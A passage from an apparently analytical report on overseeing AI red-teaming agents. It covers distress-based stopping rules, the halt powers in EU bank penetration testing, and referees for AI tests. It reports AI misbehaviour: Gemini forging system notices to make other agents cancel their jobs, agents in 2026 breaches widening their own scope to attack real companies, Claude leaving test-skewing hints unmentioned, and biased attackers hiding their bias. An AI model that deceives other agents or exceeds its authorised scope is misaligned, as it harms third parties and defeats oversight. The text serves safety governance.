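Some of the protections didn't work. Across the five models, 35% of the debriefing messages that the researchers counted would not have reached the target, because the code added them after the target's last reply or only saved them in a log. A tester who wants to debrief the target has to check that the message arrives, and even a message that arrives can't shorten the session.

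The protections also depended heavily on the user's stated purpose. Averaged over the five models, they appeared in 43% of builds when the user was mainly curious to see a model spiral into distress, 33% when the user wanted to measure emotional instability, and 3% when the user wanted to know whether pressure made a model cheat. The cheating experiment most resembles abusive red-teaming, because the user asked for berating messages between the target's attempts. No model refused to build it. Cassel and colleagues consider such research valuable for safety, so this may have been the right response. Still, an owner can't rely on an attack agent to add protections to the kind of test where she might want them most.

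In the emotional instability experiment, Claude took protective action in 51% of builds when the user gave no motive and in 98% when the user added one sentence claiming to work on AI welfare.

Some protections can distort the result. The researchers checked 160 of Claude's builds for that experiment. In 56% of them, the instructions about giving up hinted that the task might be impossible, and Claude told the user about the wording in only one build. A target that has read such a hint might react more calmly to failure, so the user would underestimate how unstable it is. Cassel and colleagues think this was an oversight, not sabotage, because Claude nearly always mentioned the tool itself.

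### A stopping rule, turn by turn

One of Claude's distress monitors used keywords to score each of the target's replies for frustration, from 0 to 10. It ended the session if the target had taken at least four turns and its last three replies had all scored 6 or more. If the bakery's chatbot scored 2, 5, 7, 6 and 8, the monitor would end the session after the fifth reply.

| Turn | Score | Last three scores | Does the test stop? |
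|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | Not enough turns | No |
| 2 | 5 | Not enough turns | No |
| 3 | 7 | 2, 5, 7 | No: fewer than four turns, and two low scores |
| 4 | 6 | 5, 7, 6 | No: the 5 is too low |
| 5 | 8 | 7, 6, 8 | Yes |

A single calmer reply resets the count. If the scores ran 9, 9, 5, 9, 9, 5 and so on, the rule would never stop the test, although the average is 7.7. A tester worried about this could average the last few scores instead.

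Claude justified the rule in a code comment, writing that continuing with a model that has clearly given up "yields little extra signal". That is plausible if the aim is to find out whether the target becomes distressed, because three high scores in a row largely establish that it does. It is much less plausible if Dana wants to know whether the chatbot will eventually promise an improper refund, since it might not do so until turn twelve.

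### What stopping early costs

Suppose Dana plans a conversation of 20 turns, and each turn independently has a 5% chance of exposing a fault. The chance of exposing at least one fault in *n* turns is 1 − 0.95^*n*, which is 64% for all 20 turns. If the rule stopped the conversation after eight turns, the chance would fall to 34%, and after five turns, to 23%. These figures are illustrative. Cassel and colleagues didn't measure how many faults such a rule would miss, because the models wrote their experiments without running them.

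Dana can recover the loss by starting again. If the turns are independent, it doesn't matter how she divides them between conversations. Three conversations of eight turns would do slightly better than one of 20, but only because they contain four more turns. Many faults, however, depend on when in the conversation the attack comes. The next table keeps the 5% chance per turn and changes only the turns at which the fault can appear.

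| When the fault can appear | One conversation of 20 turns | One of 8 turns | Three of 8 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| At any turn | 64% | 34% | 71% |
| Only in the first two turns | 10% | 10% | 26% |
| Only from turn 13 onwards | 34% | 0% | 0% |

Restarting works better for finding early faults. A chatbot might respond carelessly at first and more cautiously after a few insults, in which case the last 18 turns of a long conversation are wasted. Restarting is useless for finding late faults, because a hundred eight-turn conversations would find no more of them than one would.

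Dana's options for dealing with late faults depend on their cause. If the chatbot loses track of the owner's instructions in any long conversation, she can begin with 12 calm turns about cake and only then become abusive. The calm turns probably wouldn't trigger the stopping rule, so she would reach turn 13 with much less abuse.

If the fault comes from accumulated abuse, milder tests won't trigger it, and a rule that stops at high frustration would end conversations just as the fault became likely. Ozer and Nti's coding agents cheated more after repeated failure and criticism, which is some evidence, though not strong, that such faults exist. Dana would have to either justify a few longer runs without the rule or accept that she doesn't know whether the fault is there.

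Restarting spares the target less than it may seem to. Suppose the chatbot's scores are always low for the first two turns of a conversation and high after that. One conversation of 20 turns has 18 high-scoring replies. Four conversations of five turns each, all stopped by the rule, have 12 in total, so Dana gets the same 20 turns with a third less apparent distress. But Cassel and colleagues treat the possible moral patient as the character within a single conversation. On that assumption, which they admit is contestable, Dana has distressed four beings briefly instead of one for longer, and it isn't obvious which is worse.

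### Does the score measure anything?

A keyword scale counts words, which can appear for many reasons. The bakery's chatbot might write "I understand your frustration" to an angry customer and get a high distress score for expressing sympathy. A model trained never to mention feelings would score close to zero whatever was happening inside it. Cassel and colleagues found that 16% of Claude's builds with a distress monitor relied on keywords, a method they criticise as unreliable. A second model could tell sympathy from complaint, but it would still judge only the text.

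A model's text can depend on the tester's instructions. In the manager setting, the researchers wanted to give the manager a clear signal, so they told the insulted worker that the way others treated it affected it, and that it should say so. The worker's complaints therefore aren't evidence of spontaneous distress.

I would keep a rule like this where restarting is possible, because stopping then does little harm and might prevent something bad. A keyword score is too weak a reason to stop looking where a serious fault might appear only late in a conversation. If the real purpose is to end conversations that have become pointless, Dana should check for that directly, for instance by stopping when the chatbot's last three replies are nearly identical.

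### Distress as a way out

If high distress ends a test, a target could escape scrutiny by sounding distressed. Claude, at least, responds strongly to such language. In one version of the peer setting, it had to choose between finishing its own task and replying to another agent. The researchers varied only the other agent's message, and they wrote every version themselves, so none expressed actual distress. Claude replied in 3 of 450 decisions when the message expressed moderate frustration or less, and in 142 of 150 when the agent wrote that it had been stuck for hours and was getting pretty frustrated.

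An attack agent that decides for itself when to stop might be just as easy to sway, though that experiment was about helping rather than stopping a test. Some models also send false messages to achieve their goals. In the shared-computer setting, Gemini sent ten fake system notices to make other agents cancel their jobs, including one announcing that the simulation had ended. The other agents generally spotted the forgeries. Feigned distress would be harder to expose because there is no system record to check it against.

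If a developer trained a model on conversations in which complaints ended the pressure, the training could reward complaining, even if the model never planned any of this.

Dana can remove most of the advantage by not counting a halted conversation as a pass. Suppose she runs 100 conversations. The rule halts 30 before any fault appears, and seven of the 70 that finish expose a fault. Reporting a 7% failure rate would count all 30 halted conversations as passes. If they had continued, the failure rate could have been anywhere from 7% to 37%. She should report that range, and she can narrow it by rerunning a sample of the halted conversations without the rule.

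### Attackers with favourites

An attack agent that chose when to stop might also go easier on some targets than on others. Claude appeared to show regard for the other model's welfare in 48% of cases when that model was also a Claude, and in 36% when it wasn't. Gemini also favoured its own family, while Grok treated other Groks worse than other models.

The other agent's stated identity seems to affect Claude more than its true identity. In the shared-budget setting, Cassel and colleagues told Claude that the other agent was either Claude or GPT, regardless of which it really was. Claude gave up a purchase in 55% of sessions when told the agent was Claude and in 21% when told it was GPT. The agent's true identity made almost no difference (37% and 39%).

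The evidence for favouritism is mixed. Claude's preference for its own model family was close to zero in the manager and peer settings, and in the monitor setting it largely disappeared when the researchers repeated the test. They didn't test whether an attacker stops sooner when the target is from its own family. Anvil, which uses copies of Claude to attack Anthropic's models, got past those models' safeguards with far fewer requests than human testers needed, so any favouritism didn't prevent this.

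Reading the attacker's reasoning wouldn't reliably reveal a bias. In transcripts where Claude dealt with another Claude, it admitted in only 10% that this had influenced it, and in 71% it didn't mention the other model's identity. Hiding the target's name from the attacker is a better precaution, though the target may reveal its identity by introducing itself.

The target model's size may distort tests more than its family does. When researchers asked Claude to build experiments on 66 downloadable models, it tended to take more protective actions for targets with more parameters (a rank correlation of 0.81, where 1 would be a perfect match). When asked to deceive a model with half a billion parameters, Claude reasoned that lying to it "isn't a meaningful ethical issue".

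That may be sensible if larger models are more likely to be moral patients. But larger models are also generally more capable, so their faults may do more damage, and an attacker that protected them more would test them less thoroughly. The owner can avoid this by setting the stopping rule before the test, putting it in software that the attacker can't change, and applying it to every target she wants to compare.

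## Who should have the power to halt a test, and on what grounds?

A stopping rule covers only the events its author foresaw, so somebody also needs the power to halt a test when something else goes wrong. The law specifies who holds that power when testers attack a large European bank, but whoever sets up a test of an AI model usually decides who holds it.

### Seven possible referees

A referee needs to see the attack, act before damage spreads, have little stake in the result, and be able to stop the attack. The ratings in this table are rough.

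| Candidate | What it can see | Speed | Independence | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The exercise's organiser | The plan, the logs and the live run | Minutes, if someone is watching | Low, because it wants results | Full control of its own test |
| The model's developer | Activity on its own models, often including their reasoning | Seconds to minutes | Low, because a bad result may embarrass it | Can cut off its own models but nobody else's |
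| An outside evaluator | What the developer agrees to show it | Minutes if it runs the test, days if it only reviews it | Moderate, since the developer may choose or pay it | What its contract says |
| A contest's officials | Entries and simulated systems on their platform | Minutes | Moderate, since they need sponsors and contestants | Can disqualify people and switch off the platform |
| An ethics committee | The plan and occasional reports | Weeks | Fairly high, though it often belongs to the same institution | Can refuse or withdraw approval |
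| A public authority | What the law or an agreement entitles it to see | Days | High, unless it runs the test itself | Strong where a law provides it, otherwise weak |
| An automated monitor | Every action it has access to | Seconds | That of the people who configure it | Can block whatever the software lets it block |

One organisation can fill several of these roles. OpenAI was both organiser and developer when its agents attacked Hugging Face. AISI is a public body, but it wasn't an independent referee when Mythos 5 attacked outsiders, because it was running the test.

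An ethics committee is better suited to deciding beforehand whether to allow a study that would expose people to abuse, or a model to repeated threats, than to stopping an attack in the middle of the night. Contest officials can act quickly on their own platform, but halting a round for everyone because one agent strayed would be unpopular. Only the monitor can reliably act within seconds, but it can't determine whether there is a good reason for an alarming act.

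### How the EU controls attacks on banks

Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), the EU's most important financial firms must undergo a threat-led penetration test, normally at least every three years. Testers secretly attack the firm's live systems for at least 12 weeks, imitating attackers who might plausibly target it. Such an attack could crash a payment system, so the rules are strict about who controls it. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (European Commission, 2025) contains the binding details.

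At a large bank, an employee called the control team lead manages the test with a small team. The security staff who defend the bank don't know about the test. A public authority appoints a test manager and at least one alternate to oversee the work. For banks classed as significant, that authority is the European Central Bank (ECB). The testers must hold a certification or follow a formal code of conduct or ethical framework, according to the Act's text in Advisera's *DORA Chapter 4 Article 27*.

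Before the attack, the authority approves its scope, and both the authority and the control team approve the attack plan. The plan must list permitted and forbidden techniques, including ethical limits on deceiving staff. The regulation's prohibitions include deliberately interrupting critical services and attacking out-of-scope systems without authorisation. The ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025), written for significant banks, says contracts should also forbid blackmail and threatening or bribing employees. Once the attack starts, the testers report to the control team and the test managers at least weekly.

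| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Suspend the test because of a risk of damage | The control team lead |
| Continue it as a joint exercise with the defenders, as a last resort | The control team lead, once the authority has agreed |
| Change the scope, targets or timetable | The control team lead and the test managers together |
| Declare the attack phase finished | The control team, the testers, the test managers and the firm that researched likely attackers, all agreeing |
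| End a significant bank's test and require a new one | The ECB |
| Refuse to certify the test | The authority |

The lead may suspend a test only in exceptional circumstances that put data, assets or critical services at risk. The risk can be to the bank, its technology suppliers, its trading partners or the financial sector as a whole.

The ECB's documents differ on whether the control team lead needs the test manager's agreement to halt a test. The *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) says the control team may order a temporary or complete halt at any time if it is concerned about damage to a system. The guide for significant banks says the team may order a pause "in agreement with" the test manager. If payments are failing and the test manager can't be reached, waiting for agreement could allow further damage. The regulation takes precedence over both documents and contains no such condition,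 so the lead can apparently act alone.

The danger may come from the defenders, who think the attack is real. In an example from the ECB's *TIBER-EU Control Team Guidance* (2025), security staff shut down critical servers or file a police report. The control team lead should then pause the test and deal with the problem, revealing as little as possible so that the test can resume. GAO's investigators had no such lead at the AI companies they tested in secret.

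The test manager has power mainly over whether a test counts, and doesn't run it. Under the ECB's framework, the manager can invalidate a test for foul play, or if something has compromised its quality, safety or secrecy. The bank may continue the test to learn from it, but it gets no certificate. The European Commission strongly encourages authorities not to let test managers supervise the same firm during the test, partly to protect confidentiality.

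### What would carry over to AI models

Under the EU rules, one person can suspend a test, but adding a target requires the agreement of both the bank and the authority. Attack agents need the same arrangement, because several of the agents in the 2026 breaches widened their own scope after their reasoning led them to treat a real company as part of the exercise.

The EU also lets the control team give testers who get stuck a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network, so that they can continue from the next stage. The attack plan lists in advance what help may be available, and the final report lists any that the testers received. Blocked or impossible tasks preceded several of the 2026 breaches, so a legitimate source of help might have removed one reason for agents to look for it elsewhere. The result is less impressive when the agent had help getting in, but the later stages still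 produce useful information.

Bank testers also have to remove the malware and back doors they installed, securely delete stolen passwords and tell the bank which accounts they compromised. Halting an agent does none of this cleanup. If a monitor had halted Mythos 5 just after it published its malicious package, the package would still have been available to download.

The EU's approach to oversight is paced for human attackers and suits automated attacks poorly. The ECB expects the control team lead to spend 10 to 30 hours a week on the test during the attack phase. Even 30 hours is only 18% of the week, although a deputy should be available at all times. That may be enough to oversee people, but Dreadnode's agent made about 43 attempts a minute on Llama Scout. At that rate, an agent would make about 430 more attempts if a referee took ten minutes to respond, and nearly 2,600 if the referee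 took an hour. It could make more than 430,000 between weekly reports.

The bank's lead also has a strong motive to stop in time, because the test puts the bank's own payments at risk. An AI developer's self-interest gives less protection to outsiders, such as the companies harmed in 2026, so the rules for its tests should state that harm to outsiders is a reason to halt.

### Two proposals for AI research

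Two proposals would bring some of this discipline to AI without requiring a law. *Adversarial Evaluation Needs Rules of Engagement* (2026), an essay from the AI Research Center, calls for a written agreement before any attack on an AI system. The agreement would specify which decision the test is meant to inform, the exact version the testers will attack, and what they may do.

The agreement should also specify which events call for an immediate halt, a temporary pause, a security response or an ethics review, and name the person who can stop the test and the people to contact. The essay lists surprises that testers should plan for, such as coming across personal information, setting off a connected tool, affecting a third party or finding that a sealed environment isn't sealed. Without such a rule, the essay warns, the risk falls to "whichever evaluator happens to be at the keyboard". An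 attack agent may also run overnight with no evaluator present.

The agreement should also settle whether testers may explore a severe finding after confirming it, or must save the evidence and wait for permission. For example, if a chatbot has given a workable poison recipe, asking for nine more adds danger and would probably teach the testers little. A tester looking at a leak of invented customer records has less reason to wait.

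Some testers object that detailed rules make attacks predictable. In response, the essay recommends fixing the boundary and leaving testers free inside it. This seems right, since a ban on emailing the baker doesn't limit what an agent can say to the bakery's chatbot. The essay leaves each institution to decide who should have the power to stop the test, which is a harder question.

*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) proposes matching safeguards to the level of danger, as biology laboratories do when they work at one of four safety levels depending on what a germ can do. The scheme covers research that builds deceptive AI, not red-teaming in general, but it would probably apply to an attack agent designed to lie to a company's staff.

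A researcher scores the project from 1 to 4 on five questions: how many of five ethical principles it could violate, how severe the harm could be, how hard the harm would be to reverse, how many people it could affect, and how vulnerable they are. The worst score sets the level:

level = the highest of the five scores

The safeguards accumulate as the level rises.

| Level | Main safeguards added |
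|---|---|
| 1 | Ethics approval, consent where people take part, and a written record of how the deception works |
| 2 | Isolated code with logged access, and limits on the technical detail in publications |
| 3 | Oversight by the institution, methods for detecting the deception, and preset limits that end an experiment automatically |
| 4 | Vetted staff, notice to a government body or regulator, and an outside security audit |

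Rating a project by its highest score rather than its average can determine whether it needs an automatic stop. In one published experiment, researchers trained a model to write insecure code without warning the user. Starace and colleagues scored the experiment 3, 2, 2, 1 and 2. The average of 2 would not require an automatic stop, but the highest score puts the experiment at level 3, which requires one.

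The researcher scores the harm that could follow, assuming someone misuses the system or releases it without safeguards. That assumption would have been useful for Anthropic's hacking tests in 2026, which were supposedly isolated. The score would have been low if the researcher had relied on that isolation, but would probably have required an automatic stop if the researcher had assumed it might fail.

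The scheme is voluntary and largely untested. Starace and colleagues applied it to eight published studies and one research programme of their own, and they acknowledge that others might score the same work differently. They don't say what the automatic limits should be. Their question about vulnerability is about people, so the scheme offers little guidance on how testers should treat a model.

### When to halt at once and when to review

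Some events justify stopping before anyone has worked out what is going on. A referee can compare the two possible mistakes:

halt first if: chance that the harm is real × harm done while people investigate > cost of the halt

If the bakery's attack agent starts writing to an address that isn't on its list, even a small chance that it is about to deceive a real person is enough reason to freeze it, because a ten-minute pause would do the owner almost no harm. In an attack on a hospital's live systems, a halt could do damage if it left a system half-changed, so the testers should work out beforehand how to stop safely.

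Harm to outsiders and breaches of scope are the clearest grounds for an immediate halt. A referee should also halt the test at once if real personal data appears, if the isolation fails or if the monitor can no longer observe the agent. None of these judgments depends on why the tester is running the test, and waiting could make the harm worse in each case.

Whether cruelty is needless or repetition is wasteful depends on the question that the tester is trying to answer. A monitor that halted every conversation containing insults would halt every authorised test of how a chatbot handles insults. So somebody who has read the test plan should review such cases, perhaps after each batch of conversations, and decide whether the next batch is necessary.

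A limit set beforehand can turn some of these judgments into simple checks. If Dana's plan allows 85 angry conversations and 85 calm ones, the 171st is out of scope, and the software can block it. If the plan rules out threats of deletion, a monitor can stop the agent when it makes one. Most of the review then happens before the test, when nobody is under pressure to finish.

### Warning, limiting, pausing and ending

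Ending the whole test is often more than the situation requires. In the bakery's test, the responses might look like this:

| Event | Response | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| The agent keeps repeating an insult that has already won a refund | Warn Dana, who reviews whether she needs more repeats | Monitor, then Dana |
| The agent reaches the planned number of conversations | Limit it: no new conversations | Monitor |
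| The agent tries to open the customer mailing list | Block the action and pause the agent | Monitor, then the owner |
| The chatbot reveals a real customer's address | Pause, record the leak without the address and delete other copies | Dana |
| The agent has emailed the baker under a false name | End the test, cut off the email account and tell the baker | Owner |

Warnings work better on people than on AI agents. In AISI's replay, even an explicit prohibition didn't always stop Mythos 5, so a referee who warns an agent should also remove the tool it is misusing.

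Limiting an agent means taking away a tool, closing a network connection or slowing it down while the rest of the test continues. Pausing freezes the agent but keeps its work, so the test can resume after a false alarm. The referee may have to pause several agents at once. OpenAI's agents shared files and a message board, so others could have continued the work of any agent that stopped.

False alarms are the main reason to pause a flagged run before deciding whether to end it. Anthropic's July review found six runs with serious breaches among 141,006. Suppose a monitor had caught all six but also wrongly flagged 1% of the others. It would have raised about 1,410 false alarms, and only one alarm in 236 would have been real. Ending every flagged run would have wasted a lot of work. Pausing each one for a five-minute check would have taken about 118 hours, or roughly three weeks of one person's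 time. A large developer can spare that time, though staff may stop looking carefully when so few alarms are real.

A referee should end a test when the harm has already happened, when the agent gets round a limit, or when nobody can explain what it is doing. The organiser then has to revoke the agent's passwords, remove whatever it left behind and warn anyone affected.

### Developers who stop too much and outsiders who stop too late

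A developer with the power to halt tests could stop one that was about to embarrass it and cite safety as the reason. Outsiders would find that claim hard to check, because a real safety problem is also a reason to keep details private.

Taking away the developer's power to halt a test would be worse than risking its misuse. The developer may be the only party able to cut off its model immediately, and people outside the test shouldn't have to wait while an evaluator considers a request. It would be better to make sure the developer gains little by stopping. For example, a bank that suspended a test to hide a weakness would still have to complete one that satisfied the authority.

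AI developers don't need such a certificate, so the evaluator's contract would have to serve the same purpose. The developer could stop the test at any time, but it would have to record the reason and give the evaluator the logs. The evaluator would decide whether the reason was good enough and whether to restart in a safer form. The evaluator could also publish that the test had stopped early. An unfinished test would never count as a pass.

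This works only if the evaluator is reasonably independent. *Adversarial Evaluation Needs Rules of Engagement* points out that an outsider may still depend on the developer for money, access or permission to publish, and asks for these dependencies to be disclosed. METR, for example, wasn't allowed to assess the safeguards at OpenAI, and an evaluator in that position could hardly judge whether a halt had been necessary.

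A developer may also stop a test too late, especially if it needs the results before a product launch, so the evaluator should be able to pause the test too. If the two disagree, each could appeal to a named superior, as the lead and the test manager can under the ECB's framework when they can't agree on a crucial decision. The test would stay paused until the disagreement was settled. To keep the developer from dragging out the dispute to get its way, the contract could let the evaluator report the test as unfinished after, say, two working days.

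An outsider is too slow to stop most automated attacks directly, but can approve the halting conditions beforehand, let the monitor apply them within seconds, and read the logs afterwards. The named person at the organiser handles any attack the monitor pauses.

The developer might still set the monitor too loosely, by mistake or on purpose. The evaluator can check for this by staging a harmless breach before the test, such as having the agent try to email a dummy address. If nothing pauses the agent, the real test shouldn't start.
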